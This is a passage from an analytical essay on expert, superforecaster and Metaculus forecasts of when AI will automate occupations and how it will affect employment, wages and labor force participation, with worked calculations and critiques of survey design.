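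### From a share of tasks to whole occupations

A forecast of when machines will be able to do 90% of tasks doesn't determine how many occupations will be fully automatable by then. O*NET's 923 occupations have about 21 tasks each, or about 19,000 in total. If machines could do 90% of these, the remaining 1,900 could include two from every occupation, leaving none fully automatable. If the remaining tasks were instead concentrated in as few occupations as possible, about 92 occupations would still need people and the other 831 would be fully automatable. At 99%, anywhere from about 9 to 190 occupations could still need people.

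Researchers can avoid part of this problem by asking what share of a named job's tasks can be automated. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), German tax advisers estimated the share of core tasks that machines could do in four occupations as of 2024. They ranked tax clerks highest, followed by certified tax assistants, with auditors and tax advisers lower. For all four, most gave a lower share than an expert assessment did. But Walsh's readers had expected more automation than the experts. One possible reason is that the tax advisers were judging work they knew well, as were the AI researchers who put their own job last.

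Anthropic (2026) launched a survey in April 2026 about how people expect AI to change their own work. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks the following year. Computing and mathematical workers made up a large part of the sample, so the figure does not represent the whole workforce. "Nearly all" is also still less than full automatability. No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked in what year named occupations will become fully automatable, so the answers from October 2023 are the latest of that kind.

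## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecast for all non-physical occupations

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides the closest thing to a newer date for the automation of whole occupations. In April and May 2026, its members forecast when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel is a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting tools and builds on the work of its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, according to its *About FRI*.

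### Who sits on the panel

The surveys of AI researchers invited people who had published at particular conferences, whereas the institute looked for experts whom policymakers were likely to consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, or "waves", which began in June 2025. They included 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists.

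Of the 4,013 people on the institute's recruitment lists, 280 (7%) had completed a survey. The other participants apparently joined in other ways, such as through recommendations. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with doing the most good, and many of its members work on risks from AI. People with ties to it made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the original invitees. Staff of leading AI labs made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences and found that the results hardly changed. Weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody measured before sending the invitations, such as how soon a person expects powerful AI.

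Two other groups answer the same questions. One has 60 superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The other has about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies.

Panelists receive five or six forecasting questions about once a month, with background information and past data, and explain their answers in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with about 16 minutes for the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Experts' explanations averaged 92 words. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

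LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so the institute can tell whether individuals have changed their minds. The surveys of AI researchers could, for the most part, only compare different samples. LEAP loses some of this advantage when people leave, and 23% fewer experts completed the second wave than the first.

### What would have to happen

The question about occupations was part of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute called the event "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with many definitions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

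- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Its inference cost, the cost of running it, is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labor.

Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members would agree that such a system existed. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming it did.

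The definition differs from full automation of labor (FAOL) in several ways, some of which should make the date earlier and some later.

| LEAP's definition | FAOL | Likely effect on LEAP's date |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly non-physical occupations | All occupations | Earlier |
| 90% of the non-physical tasks in each | The whole of each occupation | Earlier |
| Up to five times the cost of labor | Cheaper than human workers | Earlier |
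| Better than professionals of 2025 | Better than human workers, with no year given | Earlier, if workers improve |
| Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Better than human workers, with no percentile given | Later, if FAOL refers to ordinary workers |
| One system for all the work | Any number of machines | Later |
| A system on sale | Machines that could be built | Later |
| Most panelists agree that it exists | No vote needed | Probably later |

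The 90% threshold is probably the most important difference. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey, raising the share of tasks from 90% to 99% added 25 years to the median forecast. LEAP's threshold is stricter than theirs in one respect, because it applies to each occupation separately. Machines that could do 90% of all tasks might still be useless in a tenth of occupations, whereas LEAP's system must be able to do most of the non-physical work in every job it covers. Even so, an occupation with 21 non-physical tasks could keep two that only people do well, and an employer might still need a person to do them. AGI as LEAP defines it could therefore arrive before any occupation was fully automatable.

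Excluding physical work removes truck drivers and surgeons but keeps AI researchers and many of the other jobs that the 2023 respondents expected to be automatable last. A forecaster who agrees with those respondents should therefore expect the exclusion to make the date only slightly earlier, while one who expects robots to lag far behind software should expect a much earlier date. Retail salespersons are a borderline case, since they spend much of the day talking and much of it carrying and arranging things.

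The cost limit is generous, but it may not make the forecast much earlier. If a worker costs $50 an hour, a system that costs $250 an hour would qualify, though few employers would buy it to save money. But if the system's running costs halved every year, it would match the worker's cost in about two years and four months.

The requirement for a single system could add several years. In the 2018 survey, it added seven and a half years to the median forecast for 90% of tasks but none to the forecast for 99%. The system must also be on sale, so one that a company kept to itself would not count. This is a realistic possibility. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that some forecasters in the panel's next wave cited Anthropic's voluntary withholding of its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability.

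LEAP's event should come well before FAOL and be easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would meet all of LEAP's conditions except being on sale as a single system and having the panel's agreement.

A footnote in the institute's summary post complicates this comparison by defining the event differently, as the first year a commercial system beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Top performance is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but this definition sets no cost limit and would allow AI to fail at an entire occupation as long as it could do the vast majority of tasks overall. The institute does not reconcile the two definitions in the post. The main text's definition gives exact thresholds, so it is more likely to reflect what panelists read, and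 the footnote may be a loose paraphrase.

Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters, had already complained about a summary of an earlier wave. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argued that the full report on the fifth wave gave a very different picture from the institute's post.

### Even odds in the late 2050s

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

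In the heading for these results, the institute says that AGI is likely this century in most experts' view and gives 2050 as their median forecast. A reader could easily take this to mean even odds by 2050. But the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the event does not happen this century. To include it, multiply the two probabilities:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100)

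For 2050, this gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Since 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, this happens around 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' overall chance would reach 50% about three years earlier if their uncertainty has a similar shape.

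These figures are approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year. An example with three hypothetical experts shows how this can affect the figures.

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Median year, if before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 95% | 2060 | 35% | 33% |
| Kofi | 80% | 2035 | 75% | 60% |
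| Mei | 40% | 2050 | 50% | 20% |

The group's median probability is 80% and its median year is 2050, as in the real panel, so the shortcut gives 40%. But the median of the three overall chances is 33%. The shortcut would be exactly right if the experts who were most confident that AGI would come also expected it earliest, because the same person would then be in the middle of both lists. That pattern seems plausible, but checking it would require the individual answers. An analyst who had them could multiply each person's two probabilities and then take the median.

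LEAP usually asks each expert for a 25%, a 50% and a 75% forecast and reports the median of each. The range from 2039 to 2065 therefore describes a typical expert's own uncertainty, not the disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that the two contributed about equally to the total variation in forecasts in the first three waves. If that were true here, a range covering the middle half of the panel's combined opinion would be about 1.4 times as wide, or roughly 37 years instead of 26.

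The even-odds date of about 2057 is the right one to compare with the AI researchers' dates, since their forecasts also included the chance that the event never happens. It is almost sixty years earlier than their 2023 date for FAOL (2116), which makes sense because the panel's definition is looser. But it is about ten years later than their 2023 date for HLMI (2047), which is odd, especially as the panel answered two and a half years after the researchers, following rapid progress in AI.

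Part of the explanation may be that LEAP's figures are medians, while the published HLMI date comes from averaging curves, which gives extreme dates more influence. The panel also includes many economists and policy specialists, although Murphy and colleagues found few differences between types of expert in the first three waves. The word "occupation" may also have made the panelists more cautious, as it seems to have done for AI researchers. LEAP asked about tasks within occupations, and its date falls between the researchers' dates for tasks and for occupations, but the surveys differ in so many ways that this only weakly supports the idea.

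Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts had. The superforecasters' record in other fields alone is therefore not a good reason to give their slightly earlier date extra weight.

### Letting the panel decide

LEAP will settle the AGI question by a vote of its panelists. It will count AI as able to outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation when more than half of the panel agrees that it can. Murphy and colleagues prefer to settle questions with reliable outside data, such as published figures on investment, but no official statistic could show whether AI has this ability. Where such data don't exist, they plan to ask panelists for their best estimate when the time comes.

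A clear rule lets the institute score forecasters. For a forecast in the form of percentiles, it uses a penalty that depends on the direction of the error:

- If the event comes later than the forecast year, the penalty is τ × (years of error).
- If it comes earlier, the penalty is (1 − τ) × (years of error).

Here τ is the probability attached to the forecast. Suppose an expert says there is a 25% chance that the event will happen by 2039. If it happens in 2049, the penalty is 0.25 × 10, or 2.5. If it happens in 2029, the penalty is 0.75 × 10, or 7.5. Under this rule, experts get the best expected score by giving the years they believe.

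The incentive is weak for a date as distant as 2050. When Murphy and colleagues described the project, they planned to run surveys for at least three years, but applying the rule to 2050 forecasts would require a panel that lasted for decades. They have also considered scoring some questions by comparing each person's forecasts with other participants' forecasts. This would allow earlier payments but would reward people partly for predicting the others' views.

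A vote also means that people are forecasting the panel's judgement as well as AGI's arrival. Imagine an expert who thinks there is a 75% chance of AGI before 2100 and is sure that the panel would recognise it. The expert also thinks that if AGI doesn't arrive, there is a 20% chance that a majority will wrongly declare that it has. This expert should answer LEAP's question with 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 80%. An expert who worries that the panel will be slow to recognise AGI should give a later year than the one in which they expect AGI.

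### The dispute over "rapid progress"

A question in the first wave caused a more serious confusion between the panel's views and the state of the world. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matched or surpassed the best humans in most domains. Panelists then predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario.

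When the institute released its working paper in November 2025, it presented this figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. The forum writer titotal detailed the argument in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and credited another member, Yarrow Bouchard, with catching the mistake.

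An expert's best estimate of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" can differ from the expert's own probability of rapid progress. For example, an expert might think rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Because the institute scores such estimates by squared error, 36% is the best answer. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

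If the expert held the same views about the panel but answered 23%, the implied chance of rapid progress would be only about 4%. The published average can't be converted this way, because nobody knows what each respondent assumed about the other panelists or whether they noticed that the question was about votes. As titotal points out, the question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

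By early December, the institute had corrected the paper to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers still defended the question's design because they wanted an answer they could score, and people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, a co-author, argued that asking people to predict their peers' judgement is also useful when a stubborn expert would choose "rapid" whatever happened. Karger added that the error had no large effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which had other supporting evidence.

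titotal accepted that the mistake did not undermine the whole paper but thought it mattered because this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general. The proposed remedy was to ask people directly for the probability of each scenario, and then to ask separate questions about the panel that the institute could score. This seems better than relying on either kind of question alone. It would show what experts believe, and the difference between their answers would show how far they trust the panel to judge correctly.

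The 2026 question about occupations avoids the worst of the problem. Panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, so the 80% figure is a probability. But it is still the probability of majority agreement, which the institute's heading about experts expecting AGI doesn't mention.

### How the panel's views changed

The eighth wave also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists divided 100% among levels of the "Technological Richter Scale", which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

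Among panelists who answered both times, the average expected level rose in every group.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of these experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026. They started lower than the experts but moved further, and ended up close to them.

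About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. Experts gave level 9 or above an average chance of 32% in the first wave and 35% in the eighth, though not all the same experts answered both waves. Experts therefore moved mainly towards seeing AI as comparable to electricity, and put only slightly more weight on anything greater.

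This revision is weak evidence of how the panel's date for non-physical occupations would have moved over the same period, because the scale measures impact on society. That impact depends on adoption as well as on what machines can do, and a technology could be as important as electricity without making any occupation fully automatable.

The ninth wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks, including catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies. It did not update the dates for occupations. The institute said the tenth wave would cover the benefits of AI.

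## Forecasts of employment by occupation from economists and Metaculus

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel will settle its question about non-physical occupations by a vote, because no official statistic measures whether machines could do a job. Other forecasters avoid this problem by predicting how many people will work in an occupation. The US government publishes that number every year, so anyone will be able to check the forecasts in 2030 or 2035.

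These forecasts are easy to score but hard to interpret. The number of people in an occupation depends on how much of its work customers want and how much each worker can do:

workers = total output ÷ output per worker

Suppose AI doubles each software developer's output. Employers would then need half as many developers if customers bought the same amount of software as before, the same number if customers bought twice as much, and 50% more if they bought three times as much. To predict how many developers will be employed in 2035, even a forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do by then would still have to guess how much software people would want.

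Demography and law also affect employment. An ageing population needs more nurses and supplies fewer workers of every kind. A legislature can require a licensed person to approve work done by a machine, or pay people an income that lets them stop working.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Automating routine work can reduce employment in one occupation and increase it in a similar one. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson give the example of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over mostly the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, leaving work that required more judgement. Fewer people could do that work, so employment fell and wages rose. Inventory clerks lost more of the tasks that had required expertise. More people could do the remaining work, so wages fell and employment grew.

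Computers took over much of the work of inventory clerks after 1980, but the number of clerks did not soon fall. Wages help to identify such cases, so a forecast of both pay and employment is more informative than a forecast of employment alone.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 worked on AI policy, mostly at think tanks.

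Participants explained their forecasts in writing, and the team asked those who contradicted themselves to revise their answers. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and few experts were willing to spend that long. Of the 4,866 the team contacted, 147 (3%) finished the survey, and the team later excluded some of them for not meeting its criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists the team had hoped to include.

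Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as reliably as people and at no more than the cost of a professional's time.

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can resolve most customer complaints.
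- **Moderate progress:** AI can handle almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. A company could replace nearly all of its customer service team, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** No freelance programmer, customer service agent, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. Robots can do the most dexterous factory work and fix the plumbing in any home.

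The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to each scenario.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses every paralegal and bookkeeper by the end of 2030, which is close to a dated forecast for those occupations. The economists' 14% is the probability that this scenario, which also includes prize-winning novels and robot plumbers, would be the best overall fit. AI could surpass every paralegal in a world that otherwise looks more like the moderate scenario, so the probability for paralegals alone should be higher than 14%.

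Like the expert panel, participants were forecasting a vote. They gave the probability that a group of experts would choose each scenario most often at the end of 2030. Before answering, they saw that members of the expert panel had, on average, expected 47.9% of panelists to choose moderate progress and 22.3% to choose rapid progress. Although these figures are vote shares rather than probabilities, some participants may have used them as a starting point. The economists' average probability for moderate progress was 47.4%, almost identical to the 47.9% they had seen.

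### Who would still be working

The survey's main measure of employment is the labor force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. People who lose their jobs still count while they look for another, but not after they stop looking. The table shows each group's median forecasts, first overall and then assuming each scenario comes true.

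| Group and year | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| AI experts, 2030 | 61.3% | 62.0% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 62.0% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 59.0% |
| Public, 2030 | 62.0% | 62.0% | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Economists, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| AI experts, 2050 | 59.7% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 58.2% | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% |
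| Public, 2050 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be in the labor force in 2050 and 6% of those to be unemployed. These figures imply that about 52% of adults would have a job, compared with about 60% at the start of 2025. By 2050 in this scenario, AI has been able to surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks for twenty years. The economists evidently thought that many people could still be employed long after AI became able to do most work.

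In their written explanations, many participants expected AI to replace workers at first and new kinds of work to appear later. On the GDP questions, economists often noted that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades to spread. Some forecasters pointed out that labor force participation could also fall because people made rich by AI might prefer leisure. Karger and colleagues add that participants may have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

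Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to 55%, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI. The total fall is 7 points, from 62% in February 2026 to 55% in 2050. Under slow progress it would be 2.8 points, so they attributed the other 4.2 points to AI. That is 60% of the total, and 4.2% of 270 million adults is about 11 million people, which they rounded to 10 million.

This estimate depends heavily on how the team weighted the economists. Experienced and North American economists had been less likely to take part, so the team gave their answers more weight, and the largest weight was about 13 times the smallest. Without the weights, the median forecast for 2050 after rapid progress was 58%, a fall of only 4 points from 62%. The weights are a reasonable correction, but with about 60 usable answers, they let a few people change the result substantially.

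### Disagreement about the effects of AI

The economists disagreed far more about what AI would do to employment than about how fast it would improve. One economist might give rapid progress a 7% chance and another 20%, roughly the lower and upper quartiles of the economists' answers. If both expect participation in 2050 to be 55% after rapid progress and 58% otherwise, their overall forecasts differ by 0.13 × 3, or about 0.4 percentage points. But when the economists all assumed rapid progress, a quarter forecast participation of 50% or less and a quarter forecast 60% or more.

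Karger and colleagues reached the same conclusion by dividing up the variance in the forecasts. For participation in 2050, about 40% of the variance came from disagreement among economists about the outcome within a scenario, and only 0.2% came from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it treats disagreement about which of those two is more likely as disagreement about economics. Two people who assumed rapid progress may also have imagined different machines. Even so, the expert panel's answers to a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 support the main point. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the original survey, but forecast 55% participation in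 2050 if it happened.

The median economist in the survey also estimated that a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult would lower participation in 2030 by 2 points. A federal job guarantee would raise it by 1 or 2 points, depending on how fast AI improved. Participation in the slowest and fastest AI scenarios for that year differed by 2.2 points. A single law could therefore change participation about as much as the speed of AI progress, so the participation rate in 2030 will be weak evidence of what AI can do by then.

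### Occupations that economists expect to grow or shrink

Karger and colleagues asked participants about 43 broad occupational groups from an international classification, such as "health professionals" and "sales workers". Each participant ranked ten of these groups by how much they expected employment to change between the start of 2025 and the start of 2030, and marked where in the ranking growth ended and decline began. About 16 economists judged each group.

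The economists were most likely to expect growth for personal service workers, personal care workers, health professionals and military occupations. They were least likely to expect it for general and keyboard clerks, other clerical support workers, machine operators and assemblers. A majority expected most manual occupations to shrink. The share expecting growth in white-collar occupations was closer to half or slightly above it.

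These results have the same limitation as Walsh's yes-or-no labels, because they show how many economists expected a decline but not how large a decline they expected. If all 16 expected the number of keyboard clerks to fall by 1%, the result would be the same as if they had all expected it to fall by 50%.

Another chart in the paper orders the groups by how consistently participants ranked them above or below zero growth. Health professionals are at the top, while drivers and sales workers are below zero. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 similarly expected truck drivers and retail salespersons to become fully automatable long before surgeons. But the two surveys may agree for different reasons, since an ageing population would increase demand for doctors even if machines could do much of their work.

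For most groups, slightly fewer economists expected growth when they assumed rapid progress, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This is surprising for customer service and clerical work, because in the scenario AI outperforms everyone at both by the end of 2030. Part of the explanation is that the forecasts stop at the beginning of 2030, about a year before the date the scenario describes, so employers would have had little time to react.

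Forecasts for 2050 allow much more time. The team asked what share of the labor force would work in each of three large categories, and the economists' median answers were:

| Category | 2025 (actual) | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care and service | 46.3% | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| Business and analytical | 20.4% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Skilled trade and industrial | 12.7% | 11.0% | 8.0% |

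The economists expected business and analytical jobs to keep almost the same share of the labor force even after rapid progress. They also expected the labor force to be smaller, so the share of all adults in these jobs would fall from about 13% to 11%. Other groups expected larger changes. The superforecasters' median forecast for the share of business and analytical jobs was 16%, and the AI experts' was 18%. The public expected care and service work to shrink to 42% of the labor force, while the economists expected it to grow to 57%.

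### The Metaculus tournament

Forecasters on Metaculus predict how much employment will change in narrower groups of jobs than the broad ones the economists ranked. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* opened in April 2026 and displays the results of a tournament with 93 questions. Of these, 35 are about how much employment in a particular occupation will change from its 2025 level. They cover 15 occupations in 2030 and 2035, and five of the 15 in 2027 as well. The others are about topics such as total employment, wages, working hours and unemployment among new graduates.

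Metaculus chose 15 large occupations that the public would recognise, and made sure to include some that researchers had rated as highly exposed to AI and some that they had not. Retail salespersons and truck drivers are not among them.

Forecasters enter a probability distribution for each question, and Metaculus combines these by taking a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Five forecasters are professionals with excellent records on at least 75 settled questions, and they must explain their reasoning. The crowd is small, with between 25 and 63 forecasters on each question as of 5 December 2026.

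The tournament offers $35,000 in prizes: $5,000 for the best comments, $10,000 for accurate forecasts on questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 for accurate forecasts on later questions. The $20,000 will not be paid until 2036, so it probably motivates forecasters less than curiosity or reputation does.

Metaculus will take the answers from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, an annual survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the bureau redefines an occupation, Metaculus will convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories. This rule is much clearer than a vote, but the bureau advises caution in using the survey to measure trends. The survey also leaves out self-employed people, so a designer's move from a company job to freelancing looks like a lost job.

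### Forecasts for nine occupations

The table shows forecasts from the statistics page of Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* on 5 December 2026. All changes are relative to 2025. The last column gives the 25th and 75th percentiles of the combined forecast, so the forecasters as a group saw a 50% chance that the result would fall in that range.

| Occupation | Median, 2030 | Median, 2035 | Middle half, 2035 |
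|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |
| Engineers | +3.7% | +4.9% | −8.0% to +22.8% |
| Physicians | +2.1% | +4.0% | −5.1% to +13.3% |
| Restaurant servers | +1.0% | −1.8% | −14.4% to +11.6% |
| K-12 teachers | −0.9% | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% |
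| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| All employment | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |

Nurses are the only one of the 15 occupations for which the middle half of the forecast range for 2035 is entirely above zero, and for no occupation is it entirely below zero. Even for software developers, the forecasters gave a better than one in four chance that employment will be higher in 2035 than in 2025. They also gave a one in four chance that it will fall by almost a third or more.

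Forecasters disagreed most about office jobs. Metaculus measures disagreement by how far the average forecaster's distribution is from the combined one, as a percentage of the range of possible answers. For 2035, disagreement was 12% for software developers and 11% for lawyers, but about 6% for teachers and physicians.

The number of software developers could fall by 10.4% whether AI transforms their work or barely affects it. Employment would fall by that amount if each developer produced twice as much in 2035 and customers bought 79% more software, or if each developer produced only 12% more and customers bought no more than before.

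The forecast decline is also slow compared with the decline of a job whose technology became obsolete. Patrick Molgaard, one of the professional forecasters, points out that employment of photographic process workers fell by half between 2010 and 2015, which is about 13% a year. The median forecast for software developers works out to a fall of about 1% a year. Metaculus quotes Molgaard's example as a reason to expect displacement to come more slowly than the technology would suggest, since even these jobs took five years to halve.

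### Fewer workers on higher pay

The tournament also has wage questions for five of the occupations, which makes it possible to look for the pattern that Autor and Thompson found among clerks. According to Metaculus, the median forecasts for 2035 were:

| Occupation | Change in employment | Change in median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | +11.8% | +10.8% |
| Designers | −7.9% | +4.2% |
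| Services sales representatives | −8.8% | +5.2% |
| Financial specialists | −9.7% | +10.0% |
| Software developers | −10.4% | +9.7% |
| All employees | −2.2% | +3.0% |

Forecasters expect the number of software developers and financial specialists to fall and their pay to rise, as happened with accounting clerks. This would happen if AI took over the simpler parts of the work and left the parts that require more expertise. They expect both the number of nurses and their pay to rise, which would happen if demand for nursing grew faster than the supply of nurses.

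The median wage could also rise without anyone getting a raise if companies stop hiring beginners, who earn the least. Forecasters expect beginners to struggle, and their median forecast for unemployment among new graduates in 2035 is 10.5%. Metaculus attributes this to AI being able to automate early-career tasks more easily than experience and judgement.

### What has changed since April

When Metaculus launched the hub, it announced that forecasters expected total employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the official projection was a rise of about 3%. It also reported averages for the most vulnerable occupations, defined as the three with the lowest median forecasts for 2035, and the least vulnerable, defined as the three with the highest. Readers can therefore calculate the same averages from the December figures.

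| Forecast for 2035 | April 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | About −3% | −2.2% |
| Three most vulnerable occupations | −17.2% | −9.6% |
| Three least vulnerable occupations | +4.6% | +6.9% |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 12% | 10.5% |
| Average working week | 34 hours | 36.5 hours |
| Trade school and community college awards | +26% | +9.6% |

The change in the total employment forecast since April is too small to mean much. On 6 December, the hub's main page still showed a median of −4%, and its figures for 2027 and 2030 also differed slightly from those on the statistics page. The forecast has become slightly more or less pessimistic, depending on the page.

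The forecast changed much more for the most vulnerable occupations. These are still software developers, financial specialists and services sales representatives, but the expected loss of jobs has nearly halved since April. Forecasts for teachers and restaurant servers worsened. In April forecasters expected both occupations to grow by 2035, but in December they expected both to shrink slightly.

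Forecasts for software developers became milder during a year in which AI improved quickly at programming. Forecasters may have decided that employers were adopting AI slowly. According to the hub, only 15% of US workers used it daily as of May 2026. Alternatively, the first forecasts came from a smaller group, and people with more moderate views may have joined after the launch. Records of how each person's forecast changed could show which happened, but the medians can't.

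### The gap with the official projection

The median forecast for total employment in 2035 is about 5 points below the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection, or roughly eight million jobs. Metaculus treats the Bureau's projection as a baseline for a future with little or no AI. If that were right, most of the gap would be the expected effect of AI.

The bureau assumes that technology will keep advancing at about its historical pace, so its official projection is not really a forecast without AI. The tournament has a better test in a question that asks what will happen to employment if AI stops improving on benchmarks and stays at roughly its 2026 level. The median answer was a rise of 0.7% by 2035, compared with a fall of 2.2% without that condition. Further progress in AI therefore seems to explain about 3 of the 5 points.

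The other 2 points remain even if AI stops improving. Some of this may be the effect of today's AI as more companies adopt it, which one professional forecaster expected to be "wide and shallow". Some may also come from the risk of a recession, because the median forecast is a fall of only 1.2% if the economy grows. These comparisons are rough because some of the differences may come from who answered. The main question had 61 forecasters, and the two conditional ones had 48 and 41. Metaculus plans to compare answers from the same professional forecasters, which would remove that problem.

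The hub makes this comparison only for total employment. The bureau also publishes projections for individual occupations, but those projections include self-employed people, whom the tournament's questions exclude. The difference matters most in occupations with many freelancers or independent practices, such as design and law.

The Metaculus crowd and the economists roughly agree about employment in 2030. The economists' overall forecasts of 61% participation and 5% unemployment imply that about 58% of adults will have jobs, down from 60% in early 2025. If the adult population grows by 2% or 3% over those five years, the number of people with jobs would fall by 1% to 2%. The median Metaculus forecast is a fall of 0.9%.

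Some professional forecasters are much more pessimistic than the crowd. Ľuboš Saloky forecast that total employment would fall by about 11% by 2035, counting people who give up looking for work. Saloky expects AI to replace old jobs faster than people find new uses for labor. Another forecaster on the hub thinks many jobs will survive until 2030 because they still need a person for some part of the work, but expects AI to end this protection by 2035. In that forecaster's view, employment would change little while AI could do most but not all of a job, then fall quickly once it could do the rest.

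### Asking for a date

None of the tournament's 93 questions is about when an occupation will become fully automatable. Settling such a question would require judging what machines could do.

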